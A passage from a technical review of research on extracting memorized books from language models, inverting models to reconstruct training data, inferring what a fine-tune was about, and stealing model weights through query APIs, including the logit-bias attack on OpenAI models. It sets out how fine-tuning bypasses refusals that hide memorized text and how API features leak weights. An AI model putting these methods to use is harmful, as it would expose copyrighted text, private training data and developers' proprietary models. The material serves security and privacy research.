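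Hints in the summary can't explain a verbatim run of several hundred words, and Cooper accepts these runs as genuine extraction. The models also often reproduced text from parts of the book that the prompt had not summarized. Such text made up 39.9% of GPT-4o's verbatim runs of more than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 14.3% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. For Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to the same excerpt.

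### Which training text brings the books out

Murakami's novels had no special effect. Fine-tuning on other randomly chosen authors gave similar results, as did fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered much less. For Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, the results were:

| Model | Coverage after Murakami | Coverage after machine-written stories | Longest run after Murakami | Longest run after machine-written stories |
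|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 19.4% | 425 words | 18 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8% | 28.2% | 326 words | 64 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.6% | 20.3% | 244 words | 90 words |

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leads a model to reproduce books it has memorized when the fine-tuning text was in the pretraining data, as Woolf's novels almost certainly were. The experiment is consistent with that, but the machine-written stories also differ from published novels in style and complexity, which could explain the result instead. Fine-tuning on human-written novels that were never in the pretraining data would distinguish between the two explanations.

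The results for machine-written stories also show that coverage can be misleading. Liu and colleagues describe them as minimal extraction, and the 18-word maximum for GPT-4o supports that. Since coverage of 19.4% can mean almost no extraction, a similar percentage for another book can't show that a model has memorized a fifth of the text. Gemini and DeepSeek did produce some longer runs, so even machine-written stories can lead a model to output a little memorized text.

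To find out where the models had learned the books, Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the 50 longest runs from each book. About 90% of the runs longer than 150 words had no exact match. When the search ignored capital letters and punctuation, most of these turned up, and about 13% were still missing. Of the 81 test books, 80 are in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirate collection. This makes it plausible that the developers trained on pirated copies of whole books, but the web search is weaker evidence for this than the 90% figure alone would be.

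The method is an awkward way to obtain a book, because the attacker needs a copy both to write the summaries and to find the matching fragments and put them in order. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o tests alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. But the tests can help establish what a model has stored, and an author who wants to know whether a model contains their book already has the copy needed to run them.

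### Whether alignment removes stored text

Liu and colleagues infer that alignment hides memorized text without removing it. Commercial services don't offer their base models for comparison, so the researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta has published both the base model and a version trained to follow instructions.

Coverage for the base model reached 92.0%. Instruction training reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, close to the level expected by chance. Fine-tuning the instruction-trained model on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although all the fine-tuning text was in English.

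The fine-tuning data contained only Murakami's novels, so a model that reproduces hundreds of consecutive words by another author after this training must have had the information in its weights beforehand, which means instruction training had not erased it. The same reasoning applies to GPT-4o, whose longest run rose from 26 words to more than 400, and to the earlier attack on ChatGPT, which recovered training text without changing the weights.

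The inference is therefore sound for long passages, but the experiment doesn't rule out that alignment removes some text. Coverage after fine-tuning remained below the base model's maximum, perhaps because instruction training had erased some text or because this method failed to extract it. Coverage is also too crude to estimate what fraction survived, since short matches make up so much of it.

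If the accounting firm trained its assistant to refuse requests for old tickets but also let customers fine-tune it, the customers' fine-tuning could weaken those refusals, even if nobody intended it to.

### Developers' statements that models hold no copies

In October 2023, OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". It described the models as large strings of numbers that software interprets and executes. Google told the office that there is "no copy of the training data" in the model itself. Liu and colleagues quote both statements and argue that their results contradict them.

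The statements are right that a model isn't a folder of documents that someone can open and read. They are also right about most of the training data, which is far too large to fit in the weights. But a file made of numbers can still contain a text, as a compressed e-book does, even though software has to interpret it.

If the statements mean that none of the training text can be recovered from the weights, the extraction results refute them. When OpenAI made its statement, it had known for more than a month that Nasr and colleagues had extracted training text from ChatGPT. Two years later, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced a 9,070-word passage of *Harry Potter* almost exactly after receiving only a few words from the book's opening.

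## Inversion experiments: reconstructing data from outputs, weights and weight differences

Extraction works on models that generate text because they can output passages they have stored. A face-recognition model takes in a photograph and returns a name and a score, so an attacker who wants to know what it was trained on has to compute backwards from its scores or weights. Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models by working backwards from the changes fine-tuning made to their weights.

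### Searching for the input behind a label

The first inversion attacks tried every possibility. Given a model that recommended doses of the drug warfarin, an attacker who knew a patient's dose and most of their other details could test each possible value of one genetic marker and keep the one that fitted best. Testing every possibility is infeasible for a photograph with 10,304 pixels because there are too many possible images.

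Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, replaced the exhaustive search with gradient descent. Their program starts from a black image $x$ and changes the pixels step by step to reduce

$$c(x) = 1 - f_{\text{name}}(x)$$

where $f_{\text{name}}(x)$ is the model's confidence that the image shows the named person. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and only the input changes.

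Researchers trained three face-recognition models on 40 people, with seven photographs of each, and reconstructed a face for every name. Crowd workers compared each reconstruction with five real photographs and either picked the matching person or answered that none matched. For the simplest model, 75% of the answers were correct, compared with less than 20% for random guessing. The two models with hidden layers produced blurrier faces and worse results.

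The attack also works without the weights if the service returns precise scores, because the attacker can change one pixel at a time and measure the effect on the score. This takes about 20,000 queries per step. The attack still reconstructed a face from the simplest model in about a minute, but Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days for each of the others. When they rounded the simplest model's scores to the nearest 0.05, the black-box attack no longer produced a recognizable face.

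Inversion can also reveal a fact about one individual. The same researchers attacked decision trees that users of a commercial service had built from lifestyle surveys and published. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, and the published files recorded how many respondents had followed each path. An attacker who knew a respondent's other answers could use the counts to infer whether that person had admitted to cheating on a partner. The attack produced no false positives for people known to be in the training data but was much less precise for everyone else.

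### Adding a prior

Gradient descent on the score alone fails against deep networks, because these networks give high scores to many images that look nothing like a face. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, ran the method on larger face-recognition models and got meaningless patterns that the models still assigned to the right person.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

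The model supplies $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the name $y$ given the image $x$. The attacker also needs $p(x)$, the prior, which describes what faces look like in general. Zhang and colleagues obtained one from public photographs of other people. They trained a generator $G$, which turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into a face, together with a discriminator $D$, which scores how realistic the face looks. The attack then searches over $z$ instead of over pixels:

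$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; \bigl[-D(G(z)) - \lambda \log C(G(z))\bigr]$$

Here $C$ is the target model's probability for the chosen person, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts relative to realism.

The private data consisted of 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities. For the most advanced target model, a separate face-recognition model identified the right person from 46% of the reconstructions and ranked the right person in its top five for 76%. Without the prior, the figures were 0% and 1%. A control that generated faces from the public data alone also scored 0%, so the identifying features must have come from the target model.

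### Why the result is usually a typical member of the class

The formula doesn't refer to any particular photograph. The target model's score is highest for features that distinguish one person from the others, and those are mostly features that the person's photographs share. The generator fills in the rest, such as the lighting and background, with plausible details. The evaluation also counts a reconstruction as a success if it shows the right person, whether or not it resembles any training photograph. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) says that a successful attack should generate realistic and diverse samples that accurately describe each class.

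How much a typical member of a class reveals depends on the classes. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a typical member is an image of that person's face. If the classes are "animal" and "vehicle", a typical member reveals almost nothing.

An experiment with handwritten digits supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained digit classifiers with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record, and found that even a very strict setting did little to stop the attack. Limiting each record's influence doesn't hide the typical shape of a 7, because that shape doesn't depend on any one person's handwriting.

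Suppose the accounting firm also had a small model that sorted tickets by type of fault. Inverting the label "failed tax filing" might yield a typical complaint about tax filings. Any customer name or invoice number in it would probably come from the prior and be fictitious.

### Recovering training points from the weights alone

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered individual training images from a classifier's weights. For certain networks that sort inputs into two classes, mathematicians had already proved that long training leads to weights with a simple form. Up to an overall scale, the weights $\theta$ approach a solution of

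$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where $\Phi(\theta; x_i)$ is the network's output for training example $x_i$, and $y_i$ is its label, either 1 or −1. The weights are thus a weighted sum of the network's own gradients at its training points. The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is zero except for examples "on the margin", the ones closest to being misclassified, so only those examples leave a trace in the equation.

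An attacker who has $\theta$ can look for points that satisfy it. The program starts with random images $x'_i$ and coefficients $\lambda_i$, and adjusts both to minimize

$$\Bigl\lVert \theta - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x'_i) \Bigr\rVert^2$$

plus penalties for negative coefficients and impossible pixel values. The attacker doesn't need to know the number of training examples, only an upper limit, because surplus points can take a coefficient of zero.

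The equation may contain enough information to reconstruct the training data. Haim and colleagues trained a network on 500 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each photograph has 3,072 values, so the dataset has about 1.5 million unknowns. The network has about 4.1 million weights, and each weight supplies one equation.

The attack recovered dozens of the photographs, noisy but clearly recognizable, and had similar success with a network trained on 500 handwritten digits. Ordinary inversion of the same networks produced only blurred images representative of each class.

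These networks were small and had trained for a million passes over the data. The attack became harder as the number of training images grew. The researchers left convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, to future work. They ran each search 100 times, producing 100,000 candidate images per network, and found the best ones by comparing them with the real training data. A real attacker would have to separate the genuine images from the noise without having the training data for comparison.

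### Different datasets, same weights

Haim and colleagues pointed out that nothing guaranteed a unique solution. A very simple classifier shows the problem. Let the output be $\Phi(w; x) = w \cdot x$, so that the gradient with respect to the weights $w$ is just $x$. Suppose that the training data consists of the point (1, 1) with label 1 and the point (−1, 1) with label −1. With both coefficients equal to ½, the equation gives

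$$w = \tfrac12 (1, 1) - \tfrac12 (-1, 1) = (1, 0)$$

The points (1, 5) and (−1, 5), with the same labels, also give $w = (1, 0)$, so nobody can tell from the weights whether the second feature was 1 or 5.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proved that real networks have the same weakness. An attacker can often merge two training points into one between them, or split one point into two on either side of it, and the equation still holds exactly, provided the points involved activate the same units of the network. For two-layer networks, if the training data doesn't vary in every possible direction, infinitely many false datasets satisfy the equation, some of them arbitrarily far from the true one.

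In scanned digits, for example, the corner pixels are nearly always black. If a pixel is zero in every training image, the equation gives it no weight in the network. One image can then be split into two, with that pixel at 100 in one and −100 in the other, without affecting the fit. An attacker who knows that no pixel can be darker than black can reject that pair. "Prior" here refers to this kind of knowledge.

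The experiments agree with the theory. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 artificial points at distance 1 from the origin, then started the search at various distances from the origin. All runs fitted the equation about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved further from 1. They also tested adding a constant to every pixel of the training photographs without telling the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered only vague features of a few images, and with a shift of 5 it failed completely.

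This is a strong objection to the idea that the weights alone determine the training data, but a weaker argument that the data is safe, because anyone attacking an image classifier knows the range of pixel values. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might also work out the data's range from the model itself.

They also conclude that longer training makes reconstruction less reliable, because it brings the weights closer to an exact solution and allows points to be split further apart. Haim and colleagues had found that longer training improved their reconstructions. The two results may be compatible, since the search in the earlier experiments already used the right pixel range.

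### Finding public text that would have the same effect

Neither method transfers easily to text, because gradient descent can't directly adjust discrete tokens in small steps as it can pixel values. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore search existing text instead of constructing new text.

They assume that the attacker has both the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_f$. A training step on a text $x$ moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla \ell(x; \theta_0)$, where $\ell$ is the loss. The attacker can compare that direction with the change that fine-tuning actually made:

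$$\text{score}(x) = -\nabla \ell(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

Picking the texts with the highest individual scores works badly because they tend to be near-duplicates. Suppose fine-tuning changed two weights by (2, 2). Two almost identical texts that each push the weights by (3, 0) score 6, and a third text that pushes them by (0, 2.5) scores 5. The two top-scoring texts together push the weights by (6, 0), which leaves the second weight unchanged. One of them and the third text together push by (3, 2.5), which is close to the direction of (2, 2). The program therefore adds texts one at a time, accounting for the combined push of those already chosen.

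To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples and selected 1,000 texts from a separate pool of 10,000. They trained new models on the selected texts and compared these models with ones trained on the real data. For the classification tasks, the pool consisted of Wikipedia passages, which the fine-tuned model labelled.

| Task and measure | Random public text | Selected public text | Real training data |
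|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| MSMARCO, 3-billion-parameter Llama, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| MSMARCO, 1-billion-parameter Llama, perplexity | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

AG News contains news stories in four categories, DBPedia contains encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, and IMDB contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

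The news result is the best of the three classification results. On the other two tasks, the selected text closed less than half of the gap between random text and the real data. For the smaller Llama model, picking the lowest-perplexity texts did practically as well (2.63) as comparing weights. The paper's account of the perplexity experiments is also inconsistent, describing MSMARCO, a collection of web passages, as the training data in one place and as the pool of candidates in another.

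The method finds substitutes for the training data. In the Llama experiments, the texts it selected were hardly more similar to the real ones in vocabulary or meaning than randomly chosen texts were. The method can return an original record only if that record is in the pool it selects from. When Morris and colleagues hid the true training examples among other text, results improved as the true examples made up more of the pool. This suggests that an attacker could use the method to locate training data that had already leaked.

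The accounting firm's tickets aren't public, so someone who stole its tuned weights couldn't recover the tickets this way. The thief might instead find a few thousand forum posts about accounting software that teach another model some of the same skills. Since the thief already has a working copy of the assistant, the posts would mainly help in building a product that doesn't contain the firm's weights.

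### Reading the subject of a fine-tune

Some methods aim only to find out what the fine-tuning data was about. Their developers mostly want to audit models for hidden or unwanted behaviour, but a competitor could use the same tools.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They averaged the difference in activations, the lists of numbers a model computes at each token, over the first few tokens. One technique converts that average into related words. Another adds an amplified copy of it to the activations while the model writes, which makes the output more like the fine-tuning data. With this addition, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking began to write a cake recipe when asked for a joke about a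 barista and a quantum physicist.

An AI agent that received this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models. Specific details were harder to identify, and the first agent received one of the top two grades on a five-point scale for only 30% of the models.

The trace seems to come from whatever the training examples have in common. If every example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by making baking-related words more likely in every context, even at the start of an unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant bias, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text mostly eliminated the trace, and training on a broad range of conversations left little or none.

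The firm's tickets all concern one accounting product, so its assistant could well carry such a trace. Someone with the tuned and original weights would probably learn that the data consisted of support correspondence about accounting software, which they could also learn from the firm's website. Learning that many tickets concerned one unannounced feature would be more valuable, but the agent usually missed details of that sort.

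*Diff Mining* is less sensitive to added text and needs only the models' logits. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, calculate for every token $v$ how much fine-tuning has raised its logit after some ordinary text $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

The method records the tokens with the largest increases at each position and counts which ones recur. After fine-tuning on baking, "cake" may rise in contexts unrelated to food, though not by enough for the model to write it. The method found more relevant tokens than the activation method did, both when the training data contained no ordinary text and when it contained twice as much ordinary text as baking text. On models with planted biases, it found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

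The logit differences can also separate several subjects in the fine-tuning data. For a model fine-tuned on both baking and comments in computer code, Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens whose logits tended to rise together. One group concerned baking, another concerned programming, and a third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals. The same method might reveal the main categories of fault in the firm's assistant's training tickets and some of the tickets' layout. A customer could do this without the weights if the service returned full logits and the customer knew which public model the firm had started from.

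In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) get a model to describe its own fine-tuning in plain sentences. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of one model on known subjects. They then trained one LoRA adapter on all the copies, so that any copy with the adapter attached would correctly answer a question about its own fine-tuning. Finally, they attached the adapter to copies it had not been trained on.

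In the first test, each copy had a favourite topic that it mentioned only when a prompt began with a secret code. The adapter made the copies name their topics without the code, which ordinary questioning rarely achieved. In the second test, each copy was trained on 100 invented news stories about one event. The adapter produced a close version of the headline the stories were based on, although that headline was never in the training data.

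The adapter needs training examples that resemble the target. One trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for headlines, and vice versa. To attack the accounting firm, a competitor would need the firm's tuned weights and would have to fine-tune thousands of copies of the same public model on invented support archives. The adapter might then produce a sentence such as "customers report that Portuguese tax forms are rejected". That could be commercially useful, but Goel and colleagues tested only sets of stories about a single event, and a ten-year archive describes thousands of events.

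## Query experiments: recovering a model's weights from its answers

Someone who can only send queries to a model cannot use the methods that compare tuned and original weights. They may still be able to calculate some of the weights, because each answer gives an equation in which the weights are the unknowns.

### Solving for a simple model

For a logistic regression, a few dozen equations are often enough. This kind of model answers a yes-or-no question by multiplying each input by a weight, adding a constant and converting the total to a probability:

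$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The right-hand form is linear in the unknowns, which are $d$ weights and one constant for a model with $d$ inputs. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) therefore needed only $d+1$ queries to recover them in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*.

Suppose the accounting firm also sells a small model that predicts whether a customer will cancel, based on the number of complaints ($x_1$) and years of custom ($x_2$). Three queries recover it completely:

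| Complaints | Years | Score returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.9% | −1.0 | $\beta = -1$ |
| 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 1.0 | $w_1 = 1 - (-1) = 2$ |
| 0 | 1 | 18.2% | −1.5 | $w_2 = -1.5 - (-1) = -0.5$ |

The attacker can now calculate the score for any customer without paying for another query.

Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions trained on a range of public datasets, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. They also attacked models in their own accounts on commercial services. On Amazon's service, they copied a digit classifier in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, not the amount of training data, so copying a model can cost much less than training it.

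Copying a model first can also reduce the number of queries needed for inversion. Reconstructing all 40 faces from the simplest of Fredrikson and colleagues' face-recognition models would have taken about 800,000 black-box queries. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to build a close copy, then inverted the copy on their own computer and got faces that looked the same. Some types of model, such as kernel logistic regression, keep training examples among their parameters. When the researchers solved for the parameters of one such model, they recovered recognizable images of handwritten digits from its training data.

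### Finding the kinks in a neural network

Many neural networks are linear in pieces. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it isn't, a rule called ReLU. As an input changes, the network's output changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off, which puts a kink in the slope. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used these kinks to calculate the weights, with methods adapted from code-breaking.

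Suppose one neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ and the network multiplies the result by 3. Near the kink, the other neurons contribute a slope of 1 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$. The network's slopes are therefore (1, 4) where the neuron is off and (7, 1) where it is on. Subtracting the first pair from the second leaves (6, −3), so the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The kink passes through the point (1, 1), so $2 - 1 + b = 0$, and the constant $b$ is −1 on the same scale.

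The scale doesn't matter, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. The attacker still has to work out the sign, because they see the slopes on both sides of the kink but don't know on which side the neuron is switched on.

To find kinks, the attacker measures slopes along a line. If the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, there is a kink in between, and the attacker can locate it by repeatedly halving the interval. Some kinks come from neurons in deeper layers, which give inconsistent ratios when measured in different places. A first-layer neuron gives the same ratios wherever the attacker measures its kink, so the attacker keeps the ratios that recur.

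Once attackers know the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and treat them as the inputs of a smaller network. Repeating this recovers one layer at a time, but each layer is harder than the last. The attacker can't set the inner values freely, and about half the neurons are off for any given input, which hides their connections. Errors also grow from layer to layer. In the 2020 experiments, an error of one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, enough to make recovery of the third fail, so the researchers had to refine each layer before moving on.

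"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" describes an attack that recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. But the attacker had to know the network's architecture, be able to send any numbers as input, and receive scores with 64-bit precision.

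### Larger networks and fewer clues

The signs were the main obstacle to attacking larger networks. For a layer of 256 neurons, trying every combination would take $2^{256}$ attempts. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues published a way to find the signs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size. They demonstrated it on a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.25 million parameters.

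That method still needed exact scores. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses only the label, such as "dog" or "car". A label doesn't reveal slopes, but an attacker can find a point where the label flips and then follow the boundary between the two labels. The boundary is flat until it bends where a neuron switches, so the bends reveal the kinks. Carlini and colleagues report recovering 935,370 parameters from a network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers that classifies small colour photographs. The best earlier label-only attack had handled at most four neurons.

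Later research suggests that depth is a more serious problem than these results imply. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that all earlier methods for recovering neurons' weight ratios were limited to three layers, which is hard to reconcile with the four-layer result. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the label-only attack. To recover that neuron's weights, the attacker has to find an input that switches it off, and this becomes exponentially harder with depth.

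In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial ReLU network, even though they gave the attack access to the network's internal values and true parameters. They recovered 51 to 57 neurons when the network used Leaky ReLU, which lets a weak signal through when a neuron is "off". They also point out that a copy can make the same predictions without having the same weights.

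*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) extracted networks with six hidden layers using only their output labels, but each layer had only 16 neurons. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs.

Large language models are much further out of reach. A model with 70 billion parameters is about 75,000 times the size of the 935,370-parameter network. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists other obstacles. Customers can send only whole tokens, so they can't change an input slightly and measure the slope of the output. Services return scores with limited precision. Transformers also contain attention, normalization and activation functions other than ReLU, which the attacks of the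 time couldn't handle.

Researchers have since made progress on the last of these obstacles. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) recovers the weights of an isolated feed-forward component of a kind common in current transformers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) deals with one complete block, including attention, but assumes a known architecture and no information about token positions. It also describes another 2026 method, for transformers with several layers, that separates the layers by scaling the input, which a customer who can only type text into a chat service cannot do.

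### Reading the last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues avoided these obstacles by starting from the other end of the model. A transformer passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and the length of that list is the model's width, $h$. At the end, the model multiplies the final list, the hidden vector $g$, by a projection matrix $W$ to get one logit for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary:

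$$z = W g$$

The vocabulary size $V$ is usually much larger than the width $h$. Llama models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths of 4,096 to 8,192. Only $h$ numbers determine all $V$ logits in a response.

Consider a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3), which the attacker can't see. The attacker sees only the logits:

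| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The logits for C are the sum of those for A and B. Any further response will also be a linear combination of the logits for A and B, so the table has rank 2 however many prompts the attacker adds. The model's width must therefore be 2.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no response is an exact combination of the others. The attacker instead calculates the table's singular values, which measure how much the responses vary in each independent direction. The first $h$ are large and the rest are close to zero. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), the values for a toy model of width 64 fall by fourteen orders of magnitude immediately after the 64th.

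The same table yields the matrix, up to an unknown transformation. Placing responses A and B side by side as columns gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = W \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker has the logits but can't separate the projection matrix $W$ from the hidden vectors $g$. For any invertible matrix $G$, a model with projection matrix $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}g$ would produce exactly the same logits. With a large model, the attacker combines many responses to reduce the effect of rounding, but this ambiguity remains.

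Carlini and colleagues first tested the attack on six open models, where they could check the results. For five of them, it found the width to within one. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. After the best-fitting transformation was applied, the recovered matrices were at least thirty times closer to the true ones than a randomly initialized matrix would be.

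### Getting the logits out of a commercial service

No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to discourage certain words. Together, these two features were enough to recover all the logits.

The attacker picks the most likely token as a reference, $R$, and adds a large bias $B$ to four others, which pushes them into the top five. If $y$ stands for a returned log-probability, then for each of the four tokens

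$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Suppose the bias is 10 and the service returns −0.05 for a boosted token and −3.05 for the reference. The difference is 3, so the token's true logit is 7 below the reference token's. The attacker can repeat this with other groups of four tokens to get the whole vocabulary's logits relative to the reference, then analyse them in the same way.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models:

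| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full matrix only from ada and babbage, then deleted the data. For both models, the extracted matrix matched the real one almost perfectly, up to the unknown transformation.

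After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. Hiding log-probabilities doesn't stop the attack if users can still set biases, because an attacker can adjust the biases until a different token becomes the most likely. The bias needed gives the gap between the logits. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were visible.

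*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reports an independent discovery of the same weakness. The researchers collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 for less than $1,000. The service gave slightly different answers to identical queries, perhaps because it ran several copies of the model on different hardware. The researchers used the difference between the scores of two unbiased tokens to identify which version had answered.

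The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless guessed a width of 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted responses would make the model look wider than it is. Most known transformers of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so the team suggested a similar number for gpt-3.5-turbo. This estimate assumes that the guessed width is right and that the model resembles others of that width, and it covers only the parameters used for each token. If gpt-3.5-turbo is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters at a time, the total could be much higher.

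Finlayson and colleagues also showed that once an attacker has mapped a model's possible outputs, about $h$ logits determine all the others. In their example, getting a complete set of scores for a new prompt then takes roughly 800 queries instead of 20,000. This helps with any attack that needs full scores, including distillation.

### Newer attacks on logits

Recent experiments need less information from the service. The 2024 attacks recovered only differences between logits, because softmax probabilities don't change if every logit rises by the same amount. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) recovers the original logits, including the part common to all of them, from the tokens a model chooses under different biases. The experimenters used this method to extract a complete projection matrix, again up to a transformation, but the matrix was only 512 by 64.

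*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proves that a model's token rankings alone approximately reveal the set of logits its projection matrix can produce. The proof assumes that hidden vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution and that all tokens' logits vary equally and are only weakly correlated with one another.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) goes beyond the last layer and finds that the logits for whole sequences of tokens also have a low-rank structure. This structure could help an attacker predict a model's answers to new prompts. A copy made this way would reproduce some of the model's behaviour without containing its weights.

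### Estimating the total number of parameters

A model's knowledge of obscure facts is a rougher guide to its size, but it requires only ordinary questions and answers. Li, whose 93 open-weight models answered more rare-fact questions the larger they were, used the trend in reverse to estimate the sizes of closed models. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score $A$ by 15.9 percentage points:

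$$A = 0.159 \log_{10} N + c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = 10^{(A - c)/0.159}$$

Small errors in the score therefore cause large errors in the size estimate. One extra percentage point raises the estimate by about 16%, and five extra points double it.

To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. Some were much further off, such as about 490 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model and about 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

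For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it is 3.5 trillion, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The true uncertainty is wider than these intervals, because the trend above one trillion parameters is based on very few open models. Refusals also distort the estimates, because the test counts them as not knowing the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 is estimated at 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, a drop Li attributes to the newer model refusing more often.

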